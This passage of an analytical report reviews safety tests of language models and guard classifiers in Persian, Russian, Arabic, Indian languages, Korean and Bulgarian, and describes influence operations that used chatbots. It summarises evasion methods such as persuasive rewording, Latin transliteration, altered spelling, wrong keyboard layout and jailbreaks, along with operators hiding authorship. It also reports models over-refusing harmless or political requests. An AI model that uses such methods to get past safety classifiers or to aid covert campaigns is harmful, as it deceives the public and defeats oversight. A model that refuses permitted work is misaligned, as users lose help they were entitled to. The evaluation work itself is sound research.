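| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 50.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 80.9 | 52.9 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.1 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 61.9 | 46.5 |

The smaller Gemma model scored above 90 on every set of safety questions but only 40.7 on the real Persian comments. This supports Pourbahman and colleagues' argument that translated tests are not enough. But the comments are mostly insults rather than requests for harmful help, so the lower score does not show that the model fails to refuse such requests.

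The scores also can't be read as attack success rates, because for safety, fairness and social norms the judge had to give 0 to any answer that was not in Persian. A clear refusal in English would score the same as harmful instructions. Model B in the joint test answered 35% of its Persian prompts in English, so this rule could lower a model's score considerably.

GPT-4o-mini also translated the English datasets, sorted items into safety, fairness and social norms, and graded the answers. Pourbahman and colleagues had native speakers review the Persian texts, but they report no comparison between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ones. One set, SocialBench, has only 16 questions, so several models' near-perfect scores on it mean little.

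They also describe Persian grammar as gender-inflected and list "gender inflection bias" as a specifically Persian form of unfairness. Persian has no grammatical gender, and even the pronoun *u* means both "he" and "she". A model can still show bias when it translates *u* into English and has to choose between the two, but that is a different problem.

ELAB left out commercial models, but *EPT Benchmark* (Mirbagheri, Mirkamali and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, along with DeepSeek v3, Llama 3.3, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3. It scored them on safety, truthfulness, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, using both language models and native Persian speakers as graders. Claude did best on most of these criteria, and Qwen did worst overall. The paper found serious weaknesses in safety across the models. The human grading makes this stronger evidence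 than ELAB's, but developers have since replaced most of these models.

### Whose idea of harm

Both Sharif benchmarks partly measure whether models follow Iranian or Islamic norms. Under one of ELAB's instructions to its judge, a model must not answer questions about sexual relations, so accurate sex education could lose points. Mirbagheri and colleagues assess models against what they call Persian-Islamic values. For example, they expect a model asked whether charging interest is ethical to follow Islamic law, which prohibits it, rather than a secular view.

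Many Iranians share these norms, and a model should be able to explain them. But Persian speakers also include people who have left Iran, people of other religions and people with none. Someone in Toronto asking in Persian about a mortgage may want ordinary financial advice. If a benchmark combines tests of these norms with tests for dangerous help, a low score could mean either that a model assists criminals or that its answers conflict with a religious rule.

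Pakzad and Nissani's policy for the asylum test is nearly the opposite on some risks. It treats censorship and needless refusal as faults, and it classes telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy as unsafe. Most general safety policies would allow that advice. In another scenario, authorities in Croatia want to search an asylum seeker's phone. GPT-5-nano rejected an answer about buying a new phone and opening new accounts, classing it as help in evading the police, although the user had suggested both.

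The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how clearly newer models reject antisemitic ideas. In March 2026, its *Lost in Translation* put eight questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. All four rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian. One question asked whether American behaviour towards Iran was "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian. Gemini identified it as antisemitic in English, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests.

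ADL acknowledges that it used a Western framework to identify antisemitism, with Persian speakers reviewing its questions and findings. Its researchers read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. The total number of answers is unclear, because ADL reports 800, but eight questions asked ten times to four models in two languages would give 640. The questions were about politics and prejudice, so the answers don't show how often newer models refuse harmful requests in Persian, such as writing a phishing message or state propaganda.

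## Russian: tests of models and classifiers

Tests in Russian cover more products than those in Persian, but the results can be harder to interpret. Russian companies build their own chatbots and classifiers. If a Russian chatbot refuses often, it may be withholding dangerous instructions, avoiding politics, or both.

### Thirty-five classifiers on the same requests

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared 35 openly released safety classifiers on 44 datasets, several of them in Russian. All three work at HiveTraceLab, which developed four of the classifiers. One of the four is HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small classifier that the team trained on 464,092 examples, 60% in Russian and the rest in English.

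The team also wrote the main Russian test set. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, such as fascism with the history of fascism, or drugs with pharmacology. A classifier that reacts only to the word "fascism" will flag both requests.

The set has 345 harmful and 4,234 harmless requests in ordinary spelling. It also has 6,355 requests with altered spelling or wording, and 945 chatbot answers, 61 of them harmful. The table shows results for eight of the classifiers.

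| Classifier | False alarm rate, ordinary requests | Miss rate, ordinary requests | False alarm rate, altered requests | Miss rate, altered requests | Miss rate, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 2% | 43% | 8% | 38% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 7% | 38% | 24% | 16% | 69% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B (NVIDIA) | 4% | 26% | 7% | 39% | 42% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B (NVIDIA) | 9% | 10% | 11% | 16% | 48% |
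| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol 0.5B | 4% | 22% | 8% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (Alibaba) | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% | 39% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% | 26% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% | 16% |

The two Llama Guard models missed about four in ten harmful requests in ordinary Russian, while Qwen3Guard 8B missed fewer than one in ten. The smallest PolyGuard model missed 22%, even though its training data includes Russian.

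All eight classifiers missed a larger share of harmful answers than of ordinary harmful requests. The miss rates for answers are rough because the test included only 61 harmful answers. The test also gave the classifiers each answer without the request that led to it, and presented the answer as if a user had written it. A classifier in a real product would normally have both the request and the answer.

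HiveTraceGuard-Pro's results are probably too favourable, because its developers used this test set to choose between versions. The model ranked third of 35 across all the datasets, but fifth without the three groups of datasets that its developers had put together.

The team also held back 156 Russian conversations until the model was finished. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 9% of the attacks in them, but it flagged 40 of the 71 harmless answers, including 22 of the 40 refusals. On the main Russian set, it had flagged only about 4% of harmless answers. The answers in the held-back set continue role-play stories from jailbreak attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

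Another test used 4,417 prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of them in Russian. However, at least 27.1% of the Russian items overlap with its training data, and 200 match it word for word. Removing the overlapping items hardly changes the score, but the team also took training data from the collection those items came from. The 99.9% therefore does not show how well the model would catch unfamiliar attacks.

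Oblakov and colleagues give results for 15 classifiers on the same attacks in English and Russian. Ten of the classifiers caught more attacks in Russian. Qwen3Guard 8B, for example, caught 83% in English and 90% in Russian. All three Llama Guard models did worse in Russian, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 66% to 53%. The set has no harmless items with which to measure false alarms, so some of the ten may just flag Russian text more readily.

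Public datasets also show that English results do not predict Russian ones. WildGuard, a classifier built for English, caught 91% of the harmful requests in the English part of Aya Red-teaming and 74% in the Russian part. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 62% in English and 70% in Russian.

### When harmful requests are rare

Most requests to an ordinary chatbot are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 Russian requests, 100 of them harmful, and the classifiers make errors at the rates in the table for ordinary requests:

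| | Llama Guard 4 | HiveTraceGuard-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 38% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 2% |
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 62 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 9,900 | 693 | 198 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 8% | 32% |

Llama Guard 4 flags about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. HiveTraceGuard-Pro does much better, but two thirds of the requests it flags are still harmless. If the service blocks everything HiveTraceGuard-Pro flags, it turns away 198 legitimate requests to stop 95 harmful ones. The service could instead send flagged requests to a second, slower check.

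The 2% rate may also underestimate false alarms for some services. It covers all 4,234 harmless requests in ordinary spelling. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of the 450 that the team paired with harmful requests and later altered, when tested in their unaltered form. At that rate, it would flag 525 of the 9,900 harmless requests, and only 15% of flagged requests would be harmful.

False alarms also depend on the topic. Oblakov and colleagues wrote a second Russian set with 110 harmful and 110 harmless requests on each of 17 topics, and the same number of answers. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged none of the harmless requests about drugs but 25% of those about weapons. It also flagged 37% of the harmless answers about cybercrime. A Russian company that teaches computer security would therefore have a false alarm rate far above the overall one.

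HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false alarm rate across all 44 datasets was 27%. Some of these datasets consist of difficult borderline cases, and others may have faulty labels. In RTP-LX, a set of toxic text, HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 92% of the Russian answers labelled harmless, and the median for all the classifiers was 91%. When most classifiers disagree with the labels this often, the labels need checking.

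### Altered spelling and keyboard layout

The altered requests keep their original meaning. Some have unusual capitals, extra symbols or Latin letters, and others are rewritten in casual Russian. Some look as if the user typed with the wrong keyboard layout, which turns a sentence into gibberish. People who switch between Russian and English often make this mistake.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false alarm rate rose from 5.3% on the original requests to 13.9% on their altered versions, and its miss rate rose from 4.1% to 12.3%. The wrong keyboard layout caused the most false alarms, at 26%, so the classifier would often block people who had forgotten to switch layouts. Casual rewriting, which the team had not included in the training data, caused the most misses, at 31%.

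Llama Guard 4's miss rate, by contrast, fell from 38% on ordinary requests to 16% on altered ones, while its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%. It probably treated the strange appearance of the text as a sign of harm. Its F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.78, but only because 43% of the altered requests were harmful, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones. If the share had stayed at 8%, its F1 would have dropped to about 0.35.

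Six rounds of added training data did not solve the problem for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. When the model got better at catching altered harmful requests, it often flagged more altered harmless ones, and the reverse also happened. The model stayed the same small size throughout, so a larger one might do better. In the table above, Qwen3Guard 8B had a 5% false alarm rate and a 15% miss rate on altered requests.

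### Twelve chat models in Russian and Kazakh

The most detailed Russian results for chat models come from the safety test by Goloburda and colleagues. They started with 3,042 questions from a Chinese safety test, translated them into English and then into Kazakh and Russian, and replaced Chinese details with local ones. For instance, a request for secret files from Tencent became one for files from Kazakhtelecom. Native speakers then wrote 1,062 questions about Kazakhstan and 597 about Russia.

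The Russian test has 4,383 questions and the Kazakh one has 3,786. Some questions ask for something risky directly, others ask indirectly, and the rest are harmless but contain risky words. Twelve models answered in Russian and eleven in Kazakh. GPT-4o judged all the answers using a list of yes-or-no questions for each kind of risk. In a sample of 1,000 Russian answers, it agreed with people 91% of the time on whether an answer was safe.

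The table shows the share of unsafe answers in Russian for six of the models. Vikhr-Nemo is an open model adapted for Russian, and YandexGPT comes from the Russian technology company Yandex. "General" combines the five risk areas that are not specific to a country, including "malicious uses".

| Model | All questions | General | Malicious uses | Kazakhstan and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT | 6.4% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 4.9% |
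| Claude | 6.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Vikhr-Nemo | 14.4% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3% | 6.8% | 9.5% | 29.2% |

Goloburda and colleagues rank YandexGPT as the safest of six models in Russian, but only because it did so well on questions about Kazakhstan and Russia, which make up 38% of the test. On the general questions, it gave the largest share of unsafe answers. On malicious uses, which include illegal activities and disinformation campaigns, it gave unsafe answers about twelve times as often as Claude.

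The judge had to consider whether each answer to these questions contradicted the official position, discussed sensitive protests or conflicts, or included criticism or alternative views. The paper doesn't list which answers count as safe. If departing from the official position counts against a model, an accurate account of a protest could be labelled unsafe.

Refusals always count as safe, even for the third of the questions that are harmless, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. YandexGPT often answered risky questions with "I don't know" or told the user to look online, sometimes in Russian when the question was in Kazakh. This mismatch led Goloburda and colleagues to suspect that the replies came from a separate filter rather than the model. Such a filter would also explain why YandexGPT gave unsafe answers to 4.9% of the local questions in Russian and 10.2%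 in Kazakh.

Most of the other models appeared safer in Kazakh than in Russian, but only the Russian test includes the questions about Russia. Goloburda and colleagues also think some models failed to detect the risk in Kazakh questions and gave vague, harmless answers.

The team also wrote versions of 500 direct questions that mix Kazakh and Russian. Four models gave the following shares of unsafe answers:

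| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0% | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| YandexGPT | 13.0% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 1.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Mixing the languages made only Llama clearly less safe. Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better on mixed questions than on Russian ones, but by only six and eight answers out of 500. YandexGPT's rate on mixed questions may be low because it understood them less well.

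### What counts as safe

POLLUX, a Russian benchmark from 2025 that scores answers against written criteria, treats avoiding sensitive or provocative topics as part of safety. Under this criterion, a model gets credit for refusing to discuss an election as well as for refusing to write a phishing message. A model that avoids politics but helps with fraud could therefore get a high score.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro also counts some political content as harmful. Its written policy lists "false authority info" and "military disinfo" as unsafe, alongside weapons and drugs, and treats neutral facts as safe. The policy does not define either political term. If an operator took them to mean anything that contradicts the Russian government, the classifier would have to flag accurate war reports that did so. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect one policy and that what counts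 as unsafe in politics is a product decision. Their paper omits one harm category that appears in the model's public files.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models from several countries about political figures in different languages. The Russian chatbots YandexGPT and GigaChat (made by the bank Sber) refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Some of the refusals were fixed texts, which suggests a filter outside the model. But the study also counted some answers as refusals when the model only said it did not know the person, so not all the refusals were censorship.

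*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes two ways to test whether a model refuses a request because of its political content. Researchers can reword the request to hide its political intent, or they can remove political concepts from the model's internal activity, keeping everything else the same. If the model then refuses less, politics was probably part of the reason.

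In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set the same political requests in China, a foreign country and a fictional place, changing nothing else. Models developed in China refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with political criticism, even when the organising was for a peaceful rally in support of the government, a pattern that general caution would not explain.

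Liu and colleagues tested models from the United States and China, along with other open models, and also found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to jailbreak. The same method would work for YandexGPT and GigaChat, using requests set in Russia, in another country and in an invented country.

A single safety score for a Russian-made model is therefore of little use to someone worried about misuse. A useful test would give separate figures for help with dangerous requests, refusals of political questions and over-refusal on everyday topics. It would also need to check political answers for accuracy, because a model that answers can still repeat state propaganda.

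### Newer models

Results on harmful requests in Russian are hard to find for current models, including YandexGPT, GigaChat and the leading American chatbots. Goloburda and colleagues tested older models, as XSafety did, and the 2026 figures from Neuwinger and colleagues cover only small open models.

Even new tests often use older models. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, gives baseline results for GPT-4o. It counted refusals, including safety warnings and referrals to support services, using a list of typical refusal phrases in Kazakh, Russian and English. GPT-4o refused 25.3% of the prompts about child exploitation and 5.5% of those about family. A refusal would often have been the wrong answer, because many of the exploitation prompts were written from the point of view of a child looking for protection and many of the family prompts asked for help. The low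 rates therefore do not necessarily mean that the model was unsafe.

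## Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Bulgarian: dialect, script and local context

Most Persian and Russian tests use formal sentences in the standard script, and few vary the country a request is about. Researchers have studied dialect, script and local content more closely in other languages. Their results offer some guidance on informal Persian, Persian in Latin letters, Dari, and Russian in Central Asia, but most of it is untested.

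### Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing and regional dialects in conversation. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, had native speakers write 24,051 safe and unsafe prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. They trained several classifiers on 70% of the prompts and tested them on another 20%. The best was a fine-tuned MARBERTv2, a model pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets. The F1 scores below are averages over all labels.

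| | Prompts in the dataset | F1, safe or unsafe | F1, type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 11,619 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Some of the high scores in the safe-or-unsafe column are poor evidence that a classifier can detect unsafe prompts. In the Palestinian and Algerian data, all the safe prompts are about adult content and all the unsafe ones are about something else, so a classifier only has to recognise the topic. Syrian is a fairer comparison for Moroccan, because both have safe and unsafe prompts about self-harm, violence and harassment, but their scores still differ by 0.11. Zaghouani and colleagues think the likely cause is that Arabic models are trained on little North African text before fine-tuning.

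They also had seven chat models answer 500 harmful prompts. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The judge model agreed with a human annotator only 78% of the time and tended to miss unsafe answers, so the true rates are probably higher. The paper does not break these results down by dialect.

A classifier trained on formal Iranian Persian may therefore do worse on Dari or everyday Persian. The drop could be larger than the drop for Moroccan Arabic, since MARBERTv2 had Moroccan examples to learn from. But Dari is probably closer to Iranian Persian than Moroccan is to standard Arabic, which could make the drop smaller, and the Arabic experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

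### Separate scores for harm and culture

A chatbot's answer can offend people even if it is harmless. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the example of recommending frog meat as a delicacy, which conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. The paper's classifier gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for how well it fits widely shared Arab norms. The company that runs a chatbot can set a different cut-off for each score.

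Three people rated the cultural fit of 1,448 answers. The largest version of FanarGuard differed from their average rating by 0.79 points, while each person differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the classifier agrees with people better than people agree with each other. But the comparison favours the classifier, because an average of three ratings is steadier than an average of two. On another measure of agreement, the human raters scored higher (0.64) than the classifier (0.54).

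The team also translated five English safety tests into Arabic. WildGuard's average F1 fell from 0.86, the best English score of any classifier tested, to 0.57, one of the worst Arabic scores. Llama Guard 3's average fell from 0.81 to 0.76, while that of PolyGuard-Qwen, which has multilingual training data, rose from 0.78 to 0.81.

The two Persian benchmarks from Sharif University combine dangerous help with breaches of Iranian or Islamic norms. Separate scores could fix this, so that a service for Persian speakers in Canada could block phishing without enforcing religious rules. No result here shows how well this would work in Persian. Developers would also have to decide whose norms to use, and FanarGuard, by design, does not account for differences between Arab communities.

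### Latin letters

The closest evidence on Persian in Latin letters comes from *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which tested 12 models on a benchmark of 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. One experiment used software to convert prompts into Latin letters, or to alternate lines in Latin and native script. The average "jailbreak success rate" was 0.76 in native script, 0.42 in Latin letters and 0.49 in the mixed version. Urdu, which uses an extended form of the Persian alphabet, had the largest drop, from 0.80 to 0.37.

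This doesn't show that Latin letters make models safer, because the tasks were harmless, based on Wikipedia text with jailbreak-style instructions added. The model had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri counted badly formatted replies as abstentions. A lower rate could mean that models were more suspicious of the instructions, understood less of the text, or made more formatting errors.

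The effect also varied widely between models. Switching to Latin letters lowered the rate by 0.64 for Gemma 2 9B, by 0.09 for GPT-4o and by almost nothing for Sarvam 1, an Indian model.

Persian in Latin letters will probably get different results from Persian in its own script, but this experiment doesn't show whether models will give more harmful help or less. People also spell less consistently than conversion software does, which may cause further errors, as altered spelling did in Russian.

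### Persuasive requests in Indian languages

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested requests that try to persuade the model, for example by appealing to authority. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful questions in six persuasive styles, then translated them into four Indian languages with Google Translate. The first column below gives average attack success rates for five open models. The second gives results from a smaller test of GPT-4o-mini that used only requests about physical harm.

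| | Five open models | GPT-4o-mini, physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.3% | 34.8% |
| Marathi | 66.5% | 44.7% |
| Bengali | 66.4% | 52.7% |
| English | 66.2% | Not reported |
| Punjabi | 58.6% | 52.2% |

Mondal and colleagues suggest that the open models do better in Punjabi partly because they write it poorly. Requiring answers in English raised the success rate of Punjabi requests about illegal activity from 69% to 82%, which supports this.

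But weak ability in Punjabi is only part of the explanation. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a model built for Hindi, gave harmful answers to 68% of the Hindi requests and 23% of the Punjabi ones, and 55% of its Punjabi answers were explicit refusals. GPT-4o-mini failed more often in Punjabi than in Hindi.

The wording of a request mattered more than which of these languages it was in. Compared with plain versions of the same questions, persuasive wording raised the attack success rate in the Indian languages by an average of 39 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 32 for Gemma 3 4B. The rates are probably a little high, since the judge model counted 4 to 8 points more successful attacks than human annotators did in each language. *IndicSafeEval* doesn't cover Persian or Russian, but if persuasion works as well in those languages, tests that use only plain requests greatly understate the risk there.

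Mondal and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which mixed-language prompts got past refusals, but they did not test this themselves. For Russian in Central Asia, the best evidence on mixing languages is still Goloburda and colleagues' Kazakh-Russian test, in which only one of four models became clearly less safe.

### Changing the language and the country separately

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of language from that of country, which XL-SafetyBench cannot do. It uses transcreation, which rewrites a request to fit another country's institutions and customs. With translation alone, a request about an American government agency would still be about America, even in Korean. The team, from Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, started with 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive security information.

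Of these, 565 mentioned no particular country, so they needed only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 had four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in each language. Translators replaced American references with comparable Korean ones, such as Groom Lake with the Anheung Test Site, then translated the result back into English to check it.

Three judge models checked each answer for up to seven kinds of harmful content specific to that request. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3 according to its severity:

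harm score = 100 × total weight of the harmful items present ÷ total weight of all items

If the items have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the answer contains only the first, the score is 50. A refusal scores 0.

Averaged over 14 models, the harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower with a Korean setting than with an American one. The two effects were not always additive. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching from English to Korean changed the score by 7 to 8 points less when the setting was Korean than when it was American.

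Most of the language effect seems to come from the jailbreaks. Experts had refined the prompts in English against American models, and translation may have spoiled the wording that made them work. When Lee and colleagues reduced the prompts to plain requests, the gap almost disappeared on average and the models split into groups:

| Models | Change in compliance from English to Korean |
|---|---|
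| Five closed models (Claude, GPT and Gemini families) | 4.5 points lower |
| Five open models (DeepSeek, Kimi, Llama, Mistral, Qwen) | 6.0 points higher |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | 15.0 points lower |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | 7.1 points lower |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | Almost no change |

The open models therefore had the weakness that the 2023 tests found, and the jailbreaks had hidden it. Some models were also generally more cautious in Korean, refusing up to about twice as many harmless requests as in English. When they did engage with the jailbreaks, 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful answers in Korean, so refusals don't explain the whole difference between the two languages.

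On two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, attacks succeeded more often when requests were adapted to Korea. Lee and colleagues say their results differ from KSAFE-MM's partly because it uses images and new requests about Korean history and society. Their method keeps the original intent and replaces the names, so it can miss harms that have no American counterpart.

The choice of judges also depended on the version. The three judges that agreed best with people on the original English answers had an F1 of 0.88 on those answers, but only 0.75 on answers to the fully Korean version.

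Testers could use the same design for Russian requests set in Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, or for requests in Iranian Persian and Dari set in Iran and Afghanistan. Goloburda and colleagues' questions about Russia and Kazakhstan differ in more than the country, so comparing them doesn't isolate the country's effect. The Korean figures can't be used to predict the size or direction of the effect in these places, but they are a reason to test plain requests as well as jailbreaks, since the two can give opposite results.

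### Judges that miss unsafe answers in Bulgarian

*Schützen* (2026), a safety test in Bulgarian and German, has 3,978 questions per language. Annotators adapted 3,663 of them from earlier tests and wrote 315 about each country. Many of the adaptations are simple, such as replacing the Chinese company ZTE with Deutsche Telekom in German and Vivacom in Bulgarian. Others changed the question itself. In Bulgarian, a question about the real cause of the Great Chinese Famine became one about the consequences of a letter written in 1876. The new question may be much easier to answer safely, so differences in results between the original and adapted questions do not necessarily reflect the country.

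The researchers compared four automatic judges with human labels on 1,462 Bulgarian and 1,225 German answers. Agreement looks high, but the published scores imply that the judges missed most of the answers that people considered unsafe:

| Judge | Agreement, Bulgarian | Unsafe answers caught, Bulgarian | Agreement, German | Unsafe answers caught, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 38 of 160 | 90.0% | 30 of 124 |
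| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.6% | 36 of 160 | 90.6% | 15 of 124 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.1% | 11 of 160 | 89.1% | 22 of 124 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 88.2% | 2 of 160 | 90.1% | 8 of 124 |

A judge that accepted everything would have reached 89% agreement in Bulgarian, more than any of these four. Such a judge would also have looked good in the joint test's Persian results.

The researchers then used Llama Guard 3 to label more than 95,000 answers from 15 models. Nearly all the models scored above 95% safe, and the paper concludes that safety carries over well even to a language with little data. That conclusion is unreliable because Llama Guard 3 missed 93% of the unsafe Bulgarian answers in the human-labelled sample, where people had judged 11% of the answers unsafe.

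The paper also states that most models did noticeably worse on questions specific to Bulgaria or Germany, but its tables show unsafe rates below 1% on these questions for every model listed, usually lower than on the general questions.

The same problem could affect tests in Dari or Central Asian Russian that use Llama Guard as the judge. Llama Guard already missed most harmful answers in standard Russian. These experiments don't show its miss rates in Dari or Central Asian Russian, and testers would need human labels for a good number of unsafe answers to measure them.

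## State influence operations in Russian and Persian

Chatbots raise three separate concerns about state propaganda in Russian and Persian. A government's operators can use a model to write posts for an influence operation (a covert, coordinated effort to sway public opinion). A chatbot can repeat a government's claims when answering an ordinary question. And a model can withhold political information in one language that it gives in another. Stricter refusals might hinder the operators, but they would not stop a chatbot from citing Russian state media, and they could leave more political questions unanswered.

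### Operators who use chatbots

Most public evidence comes from reports that AI companies publish about accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one of the most detailed Russian cases. The operators promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian, and they used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They mostly requested comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any signs that the writer was Russian.

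One operator also had ChatGPT write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels were doing.

The operators used ChatGPT only to produce publicity. They did not use OpenAI's models to make the institute's "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia. The institute's website published this index, along with research under the names of real academics. OpenAI checked 36 of these articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

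OpenAI mentions no refusals in this case. Its investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and then found the wider operation, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it first noticed the posts. Most of the posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the lower end of the third of six levels, which covers campaigns that use several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

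OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iranian operation whose operators wrote prompts in Persian and had ChatGPT produce batches of short comments in English and Spanish about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics. Accounts posing as residents of those countries then posted the comments on X. OpenAI had first disrupted the operation in August 2024, but it soon returned despite the bans.

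A likely Russian operation also came back after a ban. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), the operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos it apparently planned to make with other models.

Some operations that look like a state's work may be commercial. Candid.Technology reports that Anthropic shut down an "influence-as-a-service" network that had used Claude to run fake political personas in at least four campaigns. The operators kept records of each persona's history and had the accounts respond with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots. The activity resembled state-sponsored campaigns, but Anthropic found no link to a government.

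Neither the Burke Institute posts nor the STORM-2035 comments were in Persian. An influence operation by Iran's opponents aimed at people inside Iran would need Persian text, so it would test Persian safeguards more directly. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a user building a commercial platform to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, but this was surveillance rather than an influence operation. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, before the platform was in use.

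The companies can report only the operations they catch, and they don't report all of those. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than as typical misuse. If a company is worse at finding operations in Persian, its reports will include fewer of them, and readers could wrongly conclude that there is less misuse in Persian. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers won't appear in these reports.

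### Why checking single messages is not enough

A post praising a think tank's article is harmless if the writer means it, but in the Burke Institute case such posts were harmful because people in Russia were posing as ordinary users to promote an institute that misrepresented itself. A safety classifier that reads only the post can't determine who will publish it, under what name, or how many similar posts other accounts are publishing. A German post criticising the German government presents the same problem, since many Germans write such posts themselves.

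Some of the requests contain no political content. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese operation whose operators asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and write code to automate logging in to social media accounts. A classifier that blocked requests like these would also block a lot of office work.

Even a fairly good clue is weak when it comes from one message. Take some invented figures. Suppose that one in 10,000 messages comes from an influence operation, and that 5% of those messages ask the model to hide the writer's native language, compared with 0.5% of other messages. The table shows what happens if a classifier flags every such request:

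| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From influence operations | 100 | 5 |
| From everyone else | 999,900 | about 5,000 |

Only one flag in a thousand would be correct. Looking at whole accounts helps, because in 200 messages an operator would make about ten such requests, while an average user would make about one. But a Russian-speaking marketing manager in Berlin might also make them every day, so investigators need other evidence, such as where the account connects from and whether its text appears on fake profiles.

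Operators sometimes supply that evidence themselves, though investigators have to be able to read it. The operators behind the accounts in the June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. The Burke Institute operators' requests for channel summaries linked them to channels they had not openly connected with the institute.

One company may still see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. If one company's model drafts the posts and another's translates them, neither company has the full record.

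### What models repeat without web search

The second problem is that ordinary users may get a state's version of events without asking for it. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models for this with 75 questions in Estonian, English and Russian. The questions covered 14 themes, including the false claim that Russia was legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones (Desmarais, 2026, *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe’s flagship AI*).

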